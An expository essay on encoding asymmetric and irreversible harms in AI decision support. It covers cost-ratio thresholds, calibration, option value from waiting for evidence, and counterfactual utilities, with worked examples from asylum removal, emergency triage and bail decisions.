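# Encoding asymmetric and irreversible harms in AI decision support

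## Two errors of unequal cost: the problem and the basic decision rule

A decision-support system is software that estimates something a decision-maker cannot observe directly, such as whether a patient is having a heart attack, and often recommends what to do about it. When the question has a yes-or-no answer, the system can fail to detect a condition that is present (a false negative, or *miss*) or indicate one that is absent (a false positive, or *false alarm*). In many serious decisions, one of these errors does far more damage than the other, and some of the damage is permanent. The *cost ratio* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A ratio of 10:1 means that a miss is ten times worse, while 1:10 means that a false alarm is ten times worse.

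"Positive" means only that the condition is present, whether or not that is good news. The designer chooses which condition the system looks for, and that choice determines which error is called a "miss".

### Three decisions

An asylum authority has to judge whether a claimant would face persecution if sent home. A positive judgment means that they would. A miss sends a refugee back to danger, which breaches the duty of non-refoulement, the rule that states may not send a person to a place where they face persecution or serious harm. A false alarm gives protection to someone who did not need it. The refugee-law scholar Evans Cameron (2019), in *Toward 'fair, transparent and protection-sensitive' credibility judgments*, calls wrongful refusal "the wrong mistake". She argues that because a person is a refugee from the moment they meet the legal definition, whether or not any official recognises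 it, a state that removes a wrongly rejected refugee is in breach of its duty. Since no state can promise never to err, she reads the duty as requiring states to err on the side of granting protection.

Current tools do not estimate that danger. The UK Home Office gives its asylum caseworkers two tools built on the language model GPT-4o, one to summarise interviews and one to search country policy. The Home Office's own pilot found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group. A caseworker who reads a summary that omits a threat may underestimate the claimant's risk, so even a tool that makes no recommendation can contribute to misses.

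In emergency triage, a positive case is a patient who needs emergency care now. A miss leaves someone with a life-threatening condition waiting at home for a day or two, while a false alarm gives a place in an emergency department to someone who could have waited. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use triage as the test case in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They point out that stroke and sepsis protocols already deliberately accept false alarms to avoid misses.

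*Binary choice with asymmetric loss in a data-rich environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge who must either detain a defendant or release them on bail. Sentencing based on predicted risk has the same form. A positive case is a person who would reoffend if free. A miss releases someone who would reoffend, and a false alarm locks up someone who would not.

| Decision | Positive means | A miss | A false alarm | Where the permanent harm mainly lies |
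|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an asylum seeker | The person faces persecution on return | Removal to persecution | Protection for someone not at risk | Miss |
| Emergency triage | The patient needs emergency care now | An emergency left untreated | An unnecessary hospital visit | Miss |
| Detention or sentencing | The person would reoffend if free | Release of someone who reoffends | Prison for someone who would not have reoffended | Both |

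In the first two rows, permanent harm comes mostly from one of the two errors. Permanent harm differs from harm that is only very large because nobody can correct it later. In the third row, both errors can cause it, since a released person may kill someone and nobody can give back years in prison. Misses also vary widely in severity. Babii and colleagues use records of 8,227 defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 33% reoffended within two years. Reoffending covers everything from petty theft to homicide, so a single cost for "a miss" has to average over that whole range.

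Criminal law's traditional answer to its version of this problem is Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. Read as a cost ratio, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. But a designer cannot simply apply that ratio to forecasts of reoffending, because the maxim concerns guilt for an act already committed, not the risk of a future one.

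### A probability and a judgement of costs

Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, illustrate decision-making with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, the choice still depends on how much you mind carrying the umbrella compared with getting wet, which no improvement in the forecast can settle. An asylum decision likewise depends on both a prediction about the danger the claimant faces and a view of which mistake is worse.

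Keeping the probability separate from the cost ratio makes it easier to diagnose a system's failures. Suppose a triage system tells a patient in danger to stay at home. If it put the chance of an emergency at 2% when 40% would have been right, it needs better medical inference. If it estimated 40% and still recommended waiting, the fault lies in how it weighs the two errors, and more medical knowledge will not help. The two also call for different kinds of authority, because evidence can show that a probability is wrong but there is no such test for a cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues note that a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different ratios.

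### The threshold

The decision rule combines the probability *p* that the condition is present with the cost of a false alarm, c_FP, and the cost of a miss, c_FN. We assume for now that correct decisions have zero cost.

Acting as if the condition were present is a mistake only when it is absent, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP. Holding back is a mistake only when the condition is present, so the expected cost of holding back is p × c_FN. Acting is at least as good when

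(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

**p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)**

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the system should recommend acting. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. With a cost ratio of *r* to 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out this rule for machine learning, and it has barely changed since. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the rule is to offer support when the probability of dropout exceeds 100 / 1,100, or about 0.09.

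Now take a patient with a 20% chance of an emergency, and count the less serious error as one unit of cost.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Expected cost of sending the patient in | Expected cost of not sending | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Do not send |
| 10:1 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 2.0 | Send |
| 1:10 | 0.91 | 8.0 | 0.2 | Do not send |

The medical facts are the same in every row. At 10:1, the right recommendation is to send in a patient who is probably fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. For this patient, the recommendation changes at 4:1, so two doctors who put the ratio at 6:1 and 15:1 would both send the patient in and don't need to agree on the ratio.

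It is easy to make a small error when converting between the two scales, because a ratio of 10:1 gives a threshold of one in eleven, while a threshold of 10% corresponds to 9:1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the 10% case with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively whenever ADNEX gives 10% or more are accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for this decision ranging from 5% to 40%, which correspond to ratios from 19:1 down to 1.5:1.

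Even correct decisions usually involve some harm. Babii and colleagues give the general version of the formula, which accounts for this by defining each cost as the difference in harm between the wrong decision and the right one in the same circumstances. If a true emergency does 2 units of harm with prompt care and 12 units without it, c_FN is 10. Elkan adds the condition that each error must be worse than the corresponding correct decision. If a false alarm were no worse than correctly holding back, the best policy would be to act every time, and no prediction would be needed.

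### Calibration

The formula compares a probability with a threshold, so a wrong probability can lead to a wrong decision. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the cases given a 10% probability should turn out positive. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by imagining every ADNEX probability divided by 100. The model would rank patients exactly as well as before, but women almost certain to have cancer would now fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

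The paper's real data show a milder version of the same fault. Among 894 women with ovarian tumours, 23% more had cancer than the model's probabilities implied. With the two errors weighted 9:1, the threshold that minimised their weighted total in those data was 6%, whereas the formula gives 10%. This gap would be expected if women given a 6% probability often had a true risk nearer 10%.

Probabilities can also look right on average but be wrong at one end of the range. With a 10:1 ratio, every close call falls around 9%, so it matters far more that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies there than around 50%. Language models give some cause for concern because most of those in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues produced poorly calibrated probabilities, although they ranked patients by risk very well.

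Checking calibration requires knowing what happened, which is much easier for some of the three decisions than for others. A hospital can usually find out whether a patient had an emergency. A court sees reoffending only among the people it released. For asylum, Evans Cameron and colleagues observe that even years later it is hard to tell whether a decision was correct, because nobody learns what would have happened to a refugee who was allowed to stay, and those sent back are hard to trace. The threshold formula still applies to asylum decisions, but much of the evidence for the probability it uses is missing.

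### Operating points, and what accuracy hides

Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The miss rate and false alarm rate at a given threshold are together called the system's *operating point*. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX missed 20 of 434 cancers (5%) and flagged 164 of 460 benign tumours (36%). Plotting the share of true cases caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives a trade-off curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A better model catches more true cases at the same false alarm rate, but the cost ratio still determines which point on the curve to use.

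Yamin and colleagues used such curves to re-examine ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that Ramaswamy and colleagues had earlier tested on written patient cases. The version tested, since withdrawn, caught only 48% of emergencies, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. Other models, given no instruction about priorities, caught 94% to 100%, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

The test set held 64 emergencies and 512 other cases, so ChatGPT Health missed about 33 emergencies and raised about 51 false alarms. A hypothetical rival at the bad end of both ranges would miss 4 and raise 143. If a missed emergency counts the same as a false alarm, ChatGPT Health does better, with weighted errors totaling 84 against the rival's 147. If a missed emergency counts ten times as much, ChatGPT Health does much worse, with 381 against 183. The rival becomes the better choice when a missed emergency counts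 a little over three times as much as a false alarm.

Overall accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, does not reflect any of this because it counts every error equally. On these figures, ChatGPT Health is about 85% accurate and the rival about 74%. A program that always answered "not an emergency" would score higher than both, at 89%.

This problem gets worse as the condition gets rarer. If 1% of 10,000 patients have an emergency, "always no" is 99% accurate and misses all 100 of them. A system that catches 95 of the 100, with a 5% false alarm rate, makes 500 errors and is only 95% accurate. If a miss counts as ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the system's errors add up to 545 units of harm, compared with 1,000 for "always no". But if the false alarm rate rises to 10%, the system's total rises to 1,040, slightly worse than "always no". When only one patient in a hundred is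 in danger, even a 10:1 ratio does not justify very many false alarms.

Accuracy is still a popular measure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of them, including one devoted to fairness and accountability, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers. Flores and colleagues prove that maximising accuracy is equivalent to minimising cost when both kinds of error have equal cost. In sentencing, that means treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which few people would defend if asked directly.

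### When nobody states a ratio

Any system that sorts cases into "act" and "do not act" implies a cost ratio between misses and false alarms, even if its designer never considered costs. If the threshold for acting is probability *t*, the system behaves as if a miss were (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. Standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which, as Elkan notes, sets the threshold at 0.5 and the ratio at 1:1.

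Perhaps nobody knowingly chose a language model's decision threshold, but we can still infer its *implied cost ratio*, the ratio that best explains a system's decisions given the probabilities it assigns. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) define it this way for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asking the model for its probabilities and decisions in separate queries. If a model refers patients whenever it puts the risk above 5%, its implied ratio is about 19:1, so it treats a missed case as about 19 times as costly as an unnecessary referral, whatever its developers intended.

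In the triage study, these unstated ratios varied widely between models, and even within the same model when the researchers changed how much reasoning it did. A hospital that switches models, or reduces the reasoning to save money, may therefore change how many missed emergencies it accepts without anyone deciding to. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than the probabilities from its reported underlying model would have allowed at the same false alarm rate, so the implied ratio explains only part of its failure. Another cause may be that it followed no single consistent ratio.

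People's decisions also imply a ratio between the harms of the two errors. Evans Cameron and colleagues report that in recent years some Canadian adjudicators accepted all or nearly all of the refugee claims they heard, while others rejected every one. Differences in the claims, or in how the adjudicators read the evidence, may account for some of that gap. But adjudicators must decide even when they are in doubt, and Evans Cameron argues that a legal decision-maker can never be neutral between the two errors.

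## Describing the harms: irreversible outcomes, and harm caused versus harm not prevented

The threshold formula takes one number for the harm of a miss and another for the harm of a false alarm. Choosing those numbers requires deciding what they should include, which is difficult when a harm is permanent or when the decision-maker causes it rather than fails to prevent it. Using a larger number is sometimes enough to account for these features, but sometimes they change the decision in a way that no larger number can represent.

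### Does permanence add anything to a high cost?

Suppose the designer of an asylum system rates the harm of a wrongful removal at 100 and the harm of letting someone stay who did not need protection at 10. The first figure is high partly because persecution can do permanent damage. If the designer then adds a penalty because removal is irreversible, they count permanence twice, unless it matters for some reason other than the size of the loss.

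In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) first points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. If "irreversible" means only that restoration is impossible or very expensive, he argues, then it is one aspect of a harm's seriousness. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but people don't take special precautions against it. On this reading, the designer should count permanence as part of how serious an error is and leave the formula unchanged.

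Economists use "irreversible" in a narrower sense. An irreversible choice takes away the chance to choose differently after learning more, and the value of keeping that chance is called *option value*. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea. In Sunstein's retelling of the paper's example, the authorities must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. They can still log a preserved forest next year, but they cannot restore a logged one. If they expect to learn more about the forest's value, preserving it has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

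Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain future value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applied similar reasoning to companies. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes the book's basic example, in which a firm is deciding whether to make an irreversible investment in a factory. Next year, the price of the factory's product will move permanently up or down. Building today may be profitable on average, but waiting a year can be better because the firm can then decide not to build if the price has fallen.

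### Remove now, or wait for better evidence

In the asylum example, suppose a claimant has an 8% chance of facing persecution if removed. The expected loss is 0.08 × 100 = 8 for removal and 0.92 × 10 = 9.2 for letting the person stay. A rule for a single, final decision therefore recommends removal, since 8% is just under the 9.1% threshold.

Now suppose that better evidence will arrive in a few months, perhaps from an expert on the claimant's home region. This evidence works like a test that flags 90% of people who face persecution and 5% of people who do not. Keeping the claimant in the country until then carries a loss of 1, for the delay alone. The authority then grants protection if the result is positive and removes the claimant if it is negative.

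Waiting still leads to some mistakes. The test misses a tenth of real risks, for an expected loss of 0.08 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.80, and its false alarms add 0.92 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.46. Including the loss from the delay, the total is 2.26, far below the expected loss from either immediate choice.

| Choice | Wrongful removals | Unwarranted stays | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove now, permanently | 8.00 | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
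| Let the person stay permanently | 0 | 9.20 | 0 | 9.20 |
| Wait for the test, then decide | 0.80 | 0.46 | 1.00 (delay) | 2.26 |
| Remove now, bring the person back after a positive test | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.36 (returns) | 1.62 |

The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the authority could undo a wrongful removal at a cost of 5 once the same test result came in. That happens in 7.2% of cases, which adds 0.36. Removing first is then the best choice because it avoids the cost of delay. It remains best if bringing back people who were never in danger also costs 5 each, which raises the total to 1.85.

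The harm from an uncorrected wrongful removal is set at 100 in every row. The recommendation changes between the last two rows only because the authority's remaining options differ when the evidence arrives. Irreversibility therefore matters in addition to the size of the harm when more evidence is expected and one of the options can stay open until it arrives.

The size of the effect follows from a simple comparison:

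**option value = lowest expected cost if choosing now − expected cost if choosing after the evidence arrives**

Excluding any loss from the delay, the option value here is 8 − 1.26 = 6.74, so waiting is worthwhile as long as that loss is less than 6.74. The option value can never be negative, because an authority that receives new evidence is free to ignore it.

Fisher argues that this quantity, which environmental economists treat as the value of information, is equivalent to the value Dixit and Pindyck place on being able to postpone an investment. A decision-maker gains from postponing only by learning something before committing, and cannot benefit from information that arrives afterwards. In the asylum example the two figures differ by the loss from the delay, since the right to postpone saves 8 − 2.26 = 5.74 overall.

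### Why a higher cost ratio is a poor substitute

The same calculation works for any level of risk *p*. The expected loss is 100*p* for removing, 10(1 − *p*) for protecting, and 1 + 10*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) for waiting. Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss at each level gives two thresholds instead of one.

| Risk of persecution | Best choice if the decision is now or never | Best choice if waiting is possible |
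|---|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | Remove | Remove |
| 1.7% to 9.1% | Remove | Wait |
| 9.1% to 44% | Protect | Wait |
| Above 44% | Protect | Protect |

A designer who wants the same caution would do better to keep the cost ratio at 10:1 and add a third recommendation, to wait, than to raise the ratio. Stopping removals at every risk above 1.7% would take a ratio of about 59:1, and the system would then recommend permanent protection for everyone above that risk. For the claimant at 8%, permanent protection has a cost of 9.2, compared with 2.26 for waiting. Passing the case to a human reviewer can be a way of waiting, provided the reviewer will have better evidence.

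Once the evidence arrives, the ordinary threshold applies again. A positive result raises this claimant's estimated risk from 8% to 61%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.9%, so either result is enough to make the decision.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, cites the same economists but is more pessimistic about AI. He argues that systems built to maximise expected value commit to irreversible actions too early, and that optimisation is the wrong approach when errors are unrecoverable. The criticism is fair for a system that treats every decision as now or never, but it does not apply to maximising expected value in general. Fisher's model also maximises expected value, yet waiting is the better choice in it because the calculation includes the later decision.

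### When waiting is worth little

According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A weak test can fail to provide that opportunity. If it caught only half of the real risks and wrongly flagged 40% of the people who were safe, the expected loss from waiting would be 8.68, and immediate removal would again have the lowest expected loss. A system that recommends waiting should therefore specify what evidence it expects, when that evidence will arrive, and which result would change the decision.

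What a decision-maker learns sometimes depends on what they decide. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information comes with time whatever the decision-maker does. A bail court's situation differs because detaining a defendant for another month reveals nothing directly about whether that person would have offended if free. The court might obtain a fuller background report in the meantime, but being able to end detention later does not by itself mean that detention preserves a useful option.

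The theory also has exceptions. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, the prospect of learning favours the flexible choice if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility, but this effect fails if decision-makers strongly dislike having benefits vary from one period to the next.

### When delay does permanent harm

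In emergency medicine, the delay itself often kills the patient. For the earlier patient, with a 20% chance of an emergency and a 10:1 cost ratio, going to hospital has an expected cost of 0.8. Suppose the diagnosis will be certain by morning, but waiting does 6 of the 10 units of harm to a patient who has an emergency. Waiting then has an expected cost of at least 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the patient should go now, even though waiting would provide perfect information.

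Delay can do permanent harm in asylum cases too. If the claimant spends the wait in a detention centre, nobody can give those months back, and a value of 1 for the harm of delay is probably far too low. Above 6.74, the calculation favours immediate removal. This creates a perverse incentive if the state controls detention conditions, because treating detainees worse makes immediate removal look better. The designer should therefore include the option of letting claimants wait in freedom before concluding that waiting is too harmful.

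Sunstein raises a broader objection that every option may involve irreversible losses. The judge Richard Posner had argued that cutting greenhouse gas emissions now buys an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Sunstein replies that the money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and that using less fossil fuel may mean more nuclear power, which carries permanent risks of its own. He still thinks the losses from climate change justify spending more on prevention, but he bases this on a comparison of the size and likelihood of the losses, because irreversibility alone could support either side.

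Defenders of precaution answer that many choices are less balanced than this. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a response to critics of the precautionary principle generally, accepts that replacing offshore oil drilling with nuclear power would involve risks on both sides. But it argues that replacing some of the drilling with energy conservation would avoid a risk of catastrophe without creating a comparable one.

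Both positions seem right about different decisions. In sentencing, either error can do permanent harm, so permanence does little to distinguish them and gives the judge no reason to wait. In asylum cases, the state can reconsider the case of someone it wrongly allowed to stay, but a person it wrongly removed may be dead or impossible to find. Permanence is therefore a reason to wait before removing someone.

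Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, observes that a wrong temporary order in civil litigation can give one side an irreversible gain as well as causing the other side a loss. He would count both as errors because both distort people's incentives. That makes sense when two companies are fighting over a market, but it is less obvious that a few safe years in a new country should count as a harm at all. Anyone who gives an unwarranted stay a weight of 10 ought to be able to explain which harms the 10 represents.

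### Temporary decisions and practical reversibility

Courts already make decisions like the one in the waiting example. A preliminary injunction is a court order that holds a situation in place until the court can decide the case properly. Courts usually require a risk of "irreparable harm" to grant one, and Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, interprets this requirement as giving something up to keep options open while new information comes in. Brooks (2023) argues that preliminary decisions are distinctive because the court will get to reconsider them, so judges should weigh option value alongside the merits. Bray, in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, lists three functions of these orders: protecting the court's later remedies, previewing the final decision, and speeding up that decision.

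A decision-support system therefore needs one risk threshold for advising a pause in removal and another for advising a grant of protection. In the worked example, the authority should pause removal at any risk above 1.7% if better evidence is coming, but once that evidence arrives, it should grant protection only if the risk is above 9.1%. A system that used 9.1% for both would let the state remove many people shortly before learning that they were in danger.

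The designer needs to know how often authorities actually reverse a removal, as well as whether a court considers removal reversible. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about a US law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer warned that officials who have nearly finished a project are unlikely to tear it down, even if a later study gives them good reason to. An immigration authority might also have a procedure for bringing people back but hardly ever use it. The 1.62 in the example depends on the authority returning every claimant who tests positive, and on none of them coming to harm before then.

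Sunstein cautions that the burden of flexibility may fall on the people least able to bear it. In asylum, that is often the claimant, who waits months for a decision. He also warns that flexibility can be undesirable, because a person or government that expects pressure or weakness later sometimes does better to commit in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. An authority that keeps every file open may find it easier to reject people quietly after public attention has faded.

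### Losses that have no substitute

Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility is about uniqueness rather than waiting. He suggests that when people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species was unique and nothing can replace it. A unique good does not have infinite value, though, and people constantly make trade-offs involving things they regard as irreplaceable, including their own children's safety. Sunstein admits that this conception does not lead to any particular rule. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends the discussion to public health and medical practice.

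Officials need to see deaths and persecution reported separately from administrative expense, even if the software has to combine them to make a recommendation. An expected cost of 2.26 adds them together, as though enough of one could make up for the other. Of 1,000 claimants with an 8% risk, the waiting policy would still send 8 people back to persecution, compared with 80 under immediate removal.

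### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

If a doctor has to treat a patient now or not at all, and either mistake would end in death, the doctor cannot wait and both harms are irreversible. The remaining question is whether it is worse to kill a patient with a treatment than to let one die by withholding it. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) relates this question to the trolley problem. A driver whose brakes have failed can stay on course, in which case five people will die, or turn onto a side track and kill one. Anyone who thinks the driver should not turn believes that killing is considerably worse than letting die. The medical principle "do no harm" reflects a similar view.

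Ordinary cost functions have trouble expressing this view because they score each combination of decision and outcome. If a patient receives a drug and dies, the drug may have killed someone who would otherwise have lived, or the patient may have been certain to die either way. The function gives both cases the same score because the decision and the outcome are the same.

Ben-Michael and colleagues instead divide patients into four groups by what would happen to them with and without treatment, then score treatment relative to no treatment for each group. In the table below, u_g is the value of saving a patient, u_l is the loss from killing one, and c is the ordinary cost of giving the treatment.

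| | Would survive without treatment | Would die without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Would survive with treatment** | Treatment makes no difference: −c | Treatment saves the patient: u_g − c |
| **Would die with treatment** | Treatment kills the patient: −u_l − c | Treatment makes no difference: −c |

They call these scores *counterfactual utilities* because each one depends partly on what would have happened under the choice that the doctor did not make. The scores are *asymmetric* when u_l and u_g differ. A doctor who takes "do no harm" literally might set u_l at three times u_g. Averaged over all patients, the value of treating is

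**value = u_g × (share saved) − u_l × (share killed) − c**

The share saved minus the share killed is the overall change in survival, so the same formula can also take this form:

**value = u_g × (change in survival) − (u_l − u_g) × (share killed) − c**

If causing a death counts the same as failing to prevent one, the doctor needs to know only how much the treatment improves survival. Otherwise, the doctor also needs to know how many people the treatment kills.

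### What a clinical trial cannot reveal

Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 70% of untreated patients survive and 80% of treated patients do. The treatment may have saved 10 patients in every 100 and killed none, or it may have saved 30 and killed 20. The trial's results would be the same in both cases.

| Patients per 100 | If the treatment kills nobody | If it kills as many as possible |
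|---|---|---|
| Saved by treatment | 10 | 30 |
| Killed by treatment | 0 | 20 |
| Survive either way | 70 | 50 |
| Die either way | 20 | 0 |
| **Survivors if all are treated** | **80** | **80** |
| **Survivors if none are treated** | **70** | **70** |

The treatment kills at most 20 patients in 100, because only 20 in 100 die with it. The trial doesn't narrow the range of 0 to 20 any further, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Enrolling a million more patients would make the 70% and 80% estimates more precise, but it would not show how the patients divide among the four groups.

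Suppose a life saved counts as 1, a death caused as −3, and the treatment itself as 0. If the treatment kills nobody, its value is +0.1 per patient. If it saves 30 in 100 and kills 20, its value is 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.3. The treatment is worth giving only if it kills fewer than 5 in every 100 patients, and the trial cannot show whether it does.

Knowing more about each patient can help where a larger trial cannot. Suppose a blood marker divides the patients into two equal halves. Treatment raises survival from 50% to 100% in the first half and lowers it from 90% to 60% in the second. Average survival is still 70% without treatment and 80% with it. But treatment kills nobody in the first half, since everyone there survives it, and kills at least 30% of the second half. Treating only the first half would raise overall survival to 95%, and the dispute about how to weigh deaths caused against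 deaths not prevented would no longer matter. Most markers are far less informative, but a better predictive model can sometimes settle a decision that seemed to depend on those weights.

### Choosing by the worst case

When the uncertainty remains, Ben-Michael and colleagues use a *minimax* rule, which picks the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. They compare each policy with treating nobody, treating everybody, and an imaginary "oracle" that knows how many patients in each category the treatment would kill. A policy's shortfall against the oracle is called *regret*.

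If a death caused counts three times as much as a life saved, the answer for the treatment that raises survival from 70% to 80% depends on the choice of reference.

| Reference | Worst loss from treating | Worst loss from withholding | Recommendation | Treated survival needed to recommend treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.3 | 0 | Withhold | 90% |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 0.1 | Treat | 70% |
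| The oracle | 0.3 | 0.1 | Withhold | 85% |

The last column shows how strong the trial results would have to be if untreated survival stayed at 70%. A hospital that normally withholds the treatment would require 90%, while one that normally gives it would keep giving it as long as it did not reduce survival. The two hospitals could differ in this way even if they agreed on all the evidence and on how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. A designer who uses this method should therefore record the reference policy along with the weights, because an auditor who knows only the weights could not work out what the system should recommend.

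Ben-Michael and colleagues also show how to replace the weights with an error cap. The system then misses as few useful treatments as possible while keeping the share of patients it harms below a fixed limit. Some officials may find a limit of 5% easier to defend than a weight of 3. But the same lack of evidence makes the cap hard to apply. To be sure of meeting a 5% limit, a hospital would have to reject this treatment too, because the trial cannot rule out that it kills 20% of patients.

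### The heart catheter study

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. This diagnostic procedure can guide life-saving treatment, but it is invasive and can do harm. Their data came from an observational study published in 1996 and covered 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. They estimated that it increased deaths within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points on average. Doctors had chosen which patients received it, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the recorded patient characteristics account for those choices.

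They first tried a simple rule based on a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. When causing a death and failing to prevent one counted equally, the rule assigned the catheter only to patients without an order who had less than a 50% chance of survival. As the weight on causing a death rose to twice the weight on failing to prevent one, the rule with "treat nobody" as its reference assigned the catheter to fewer patients, and eventually to none. When causing a death counted half as much as failing to prevent one, the rule with "treat everybody" as its reference assigned it to almost everyone without an order and most of those with one. The results for the rules based on regret changed in the same directions, but by less.

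They then built rules from several clinical measurements and calculated how many patients each rule could treat wrongly in the worst case. A rule that used the catheter on almost nobody could deny a useful catheter to up to 25% of patients. One that used it on almost everybody could harm up to 30%. The rule with equal weights fell between them. It could withhold a useful catheter from over 18% of patients and give a harmful one to up to 6%, and it had lower expected mortality than the rules at either extreme.

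### The case against extra weight on harm

As that last result suggests, the main objection to these weights is that they can lead to more deaths. If 1,000 patients could have the treatment that raises survival from 70% to 80%, a hospital that withholds it should expect 100 more of them to die. None of the patients knows which of the four groups they belong to, so if asked beforehand, each would presumably prefer an 80% chance of survival to a 70% chance. A rule meant to protect patients from harm would deny them a treatment they all had reason to want.

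Someone who accepts the asymmetry can reply that a patient killed by a treatment has a complaint against the doctor that a patient killed by a disease does not. Patients also have to trust that their doctors will not sacrifice some of them to save more of the others. But when a treated patient dies, neither the family nor the doctor can usually tell whether the treatment was to blame, and the trial cannot even show that the treatment killed anyone.

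Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a treatment by the chances it gives each patient beforehand or by what it eventually does to particular people. Consent also matters. A patient who understands both numbers can choose the 80%, and it is hard to see why a hospital should override that choice to avoid harming the same patient. A defendant facing prison has not consented, so the argument from better chances is much weaker in that case.

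Applying the distinction outside medicine requires deciding which option counts as the act. In sentencing, imprisonment is the act, so someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will give more weight to false alarms. In asylum cases, removal is the act, so the same person will give more weight to misses. The duty of non-refoulement is also framed as a prohibition on an act.

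Harm from triage software is harder to classify. If an app tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, and that person would otherwise have gone to hospital, the advice has arguably caused any harm that follows. If the person was never going to go, the app only failed to prevent the harm. Two users could receive the same advice and suffer the same harm, but the harms would be classified differently if only one of them had planned to go to hospital. An app that does not ask users about their plans cannot apply this distinction.

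### Scores that a trial can measure

Later researchers have looked for counterfactual scores that do not depend on unobservable numbers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies bail decisions in Utah, where judges choose between releasing a person and imposing cash bail. An ordinary risk score predicts whether the person will commit a crime if released. *Triage Score* also considers what would happen under cash bail, which again produces four groups: people who would commit no crime either way, people who would commit one either way, people whose crime bail would prevent, and people whom bail would provoke into committing one. A risk score cannot distinguish someone whose crime bail would prevent from someone who would offend regardless, although bail would not prevent a crime by the second person.

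An *additive* score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on what happens under the chosen option and one that depends on what would have happened under the alternative. A court can estimate each part separately, so it doesn't need the missing evidence about how the two outcomes pair up in any one person. In preliminary results, recommendations based on these scores were more lenient than those based on risk scores.

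An additive score cannot represent the "do no harm" weights from the medical example. Suppose treatment would save one patient and kill another. One of them survives if both are treated, and one survives if neither is. The same is true of a pair in which one patient survives either way and the other dies either way. An additive score must give the two pairs the same total value, and a trial cannot distinguish them either. But the "do no harm" weights give the first pair a score of 1 − 3 = −2 and the second a score of 0.

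Imai and colleagues state that additivity is necessary and sufficient for estimating the expected score from this kind of data without further assumptions. A designer who wants a score that a trial can measure therefore has to give up the rule that causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one, at least if treating patients whom the treatment does not affect leaves the score unchanged. Keeping the rule requires choosing a reference policy and planning for the worst case.

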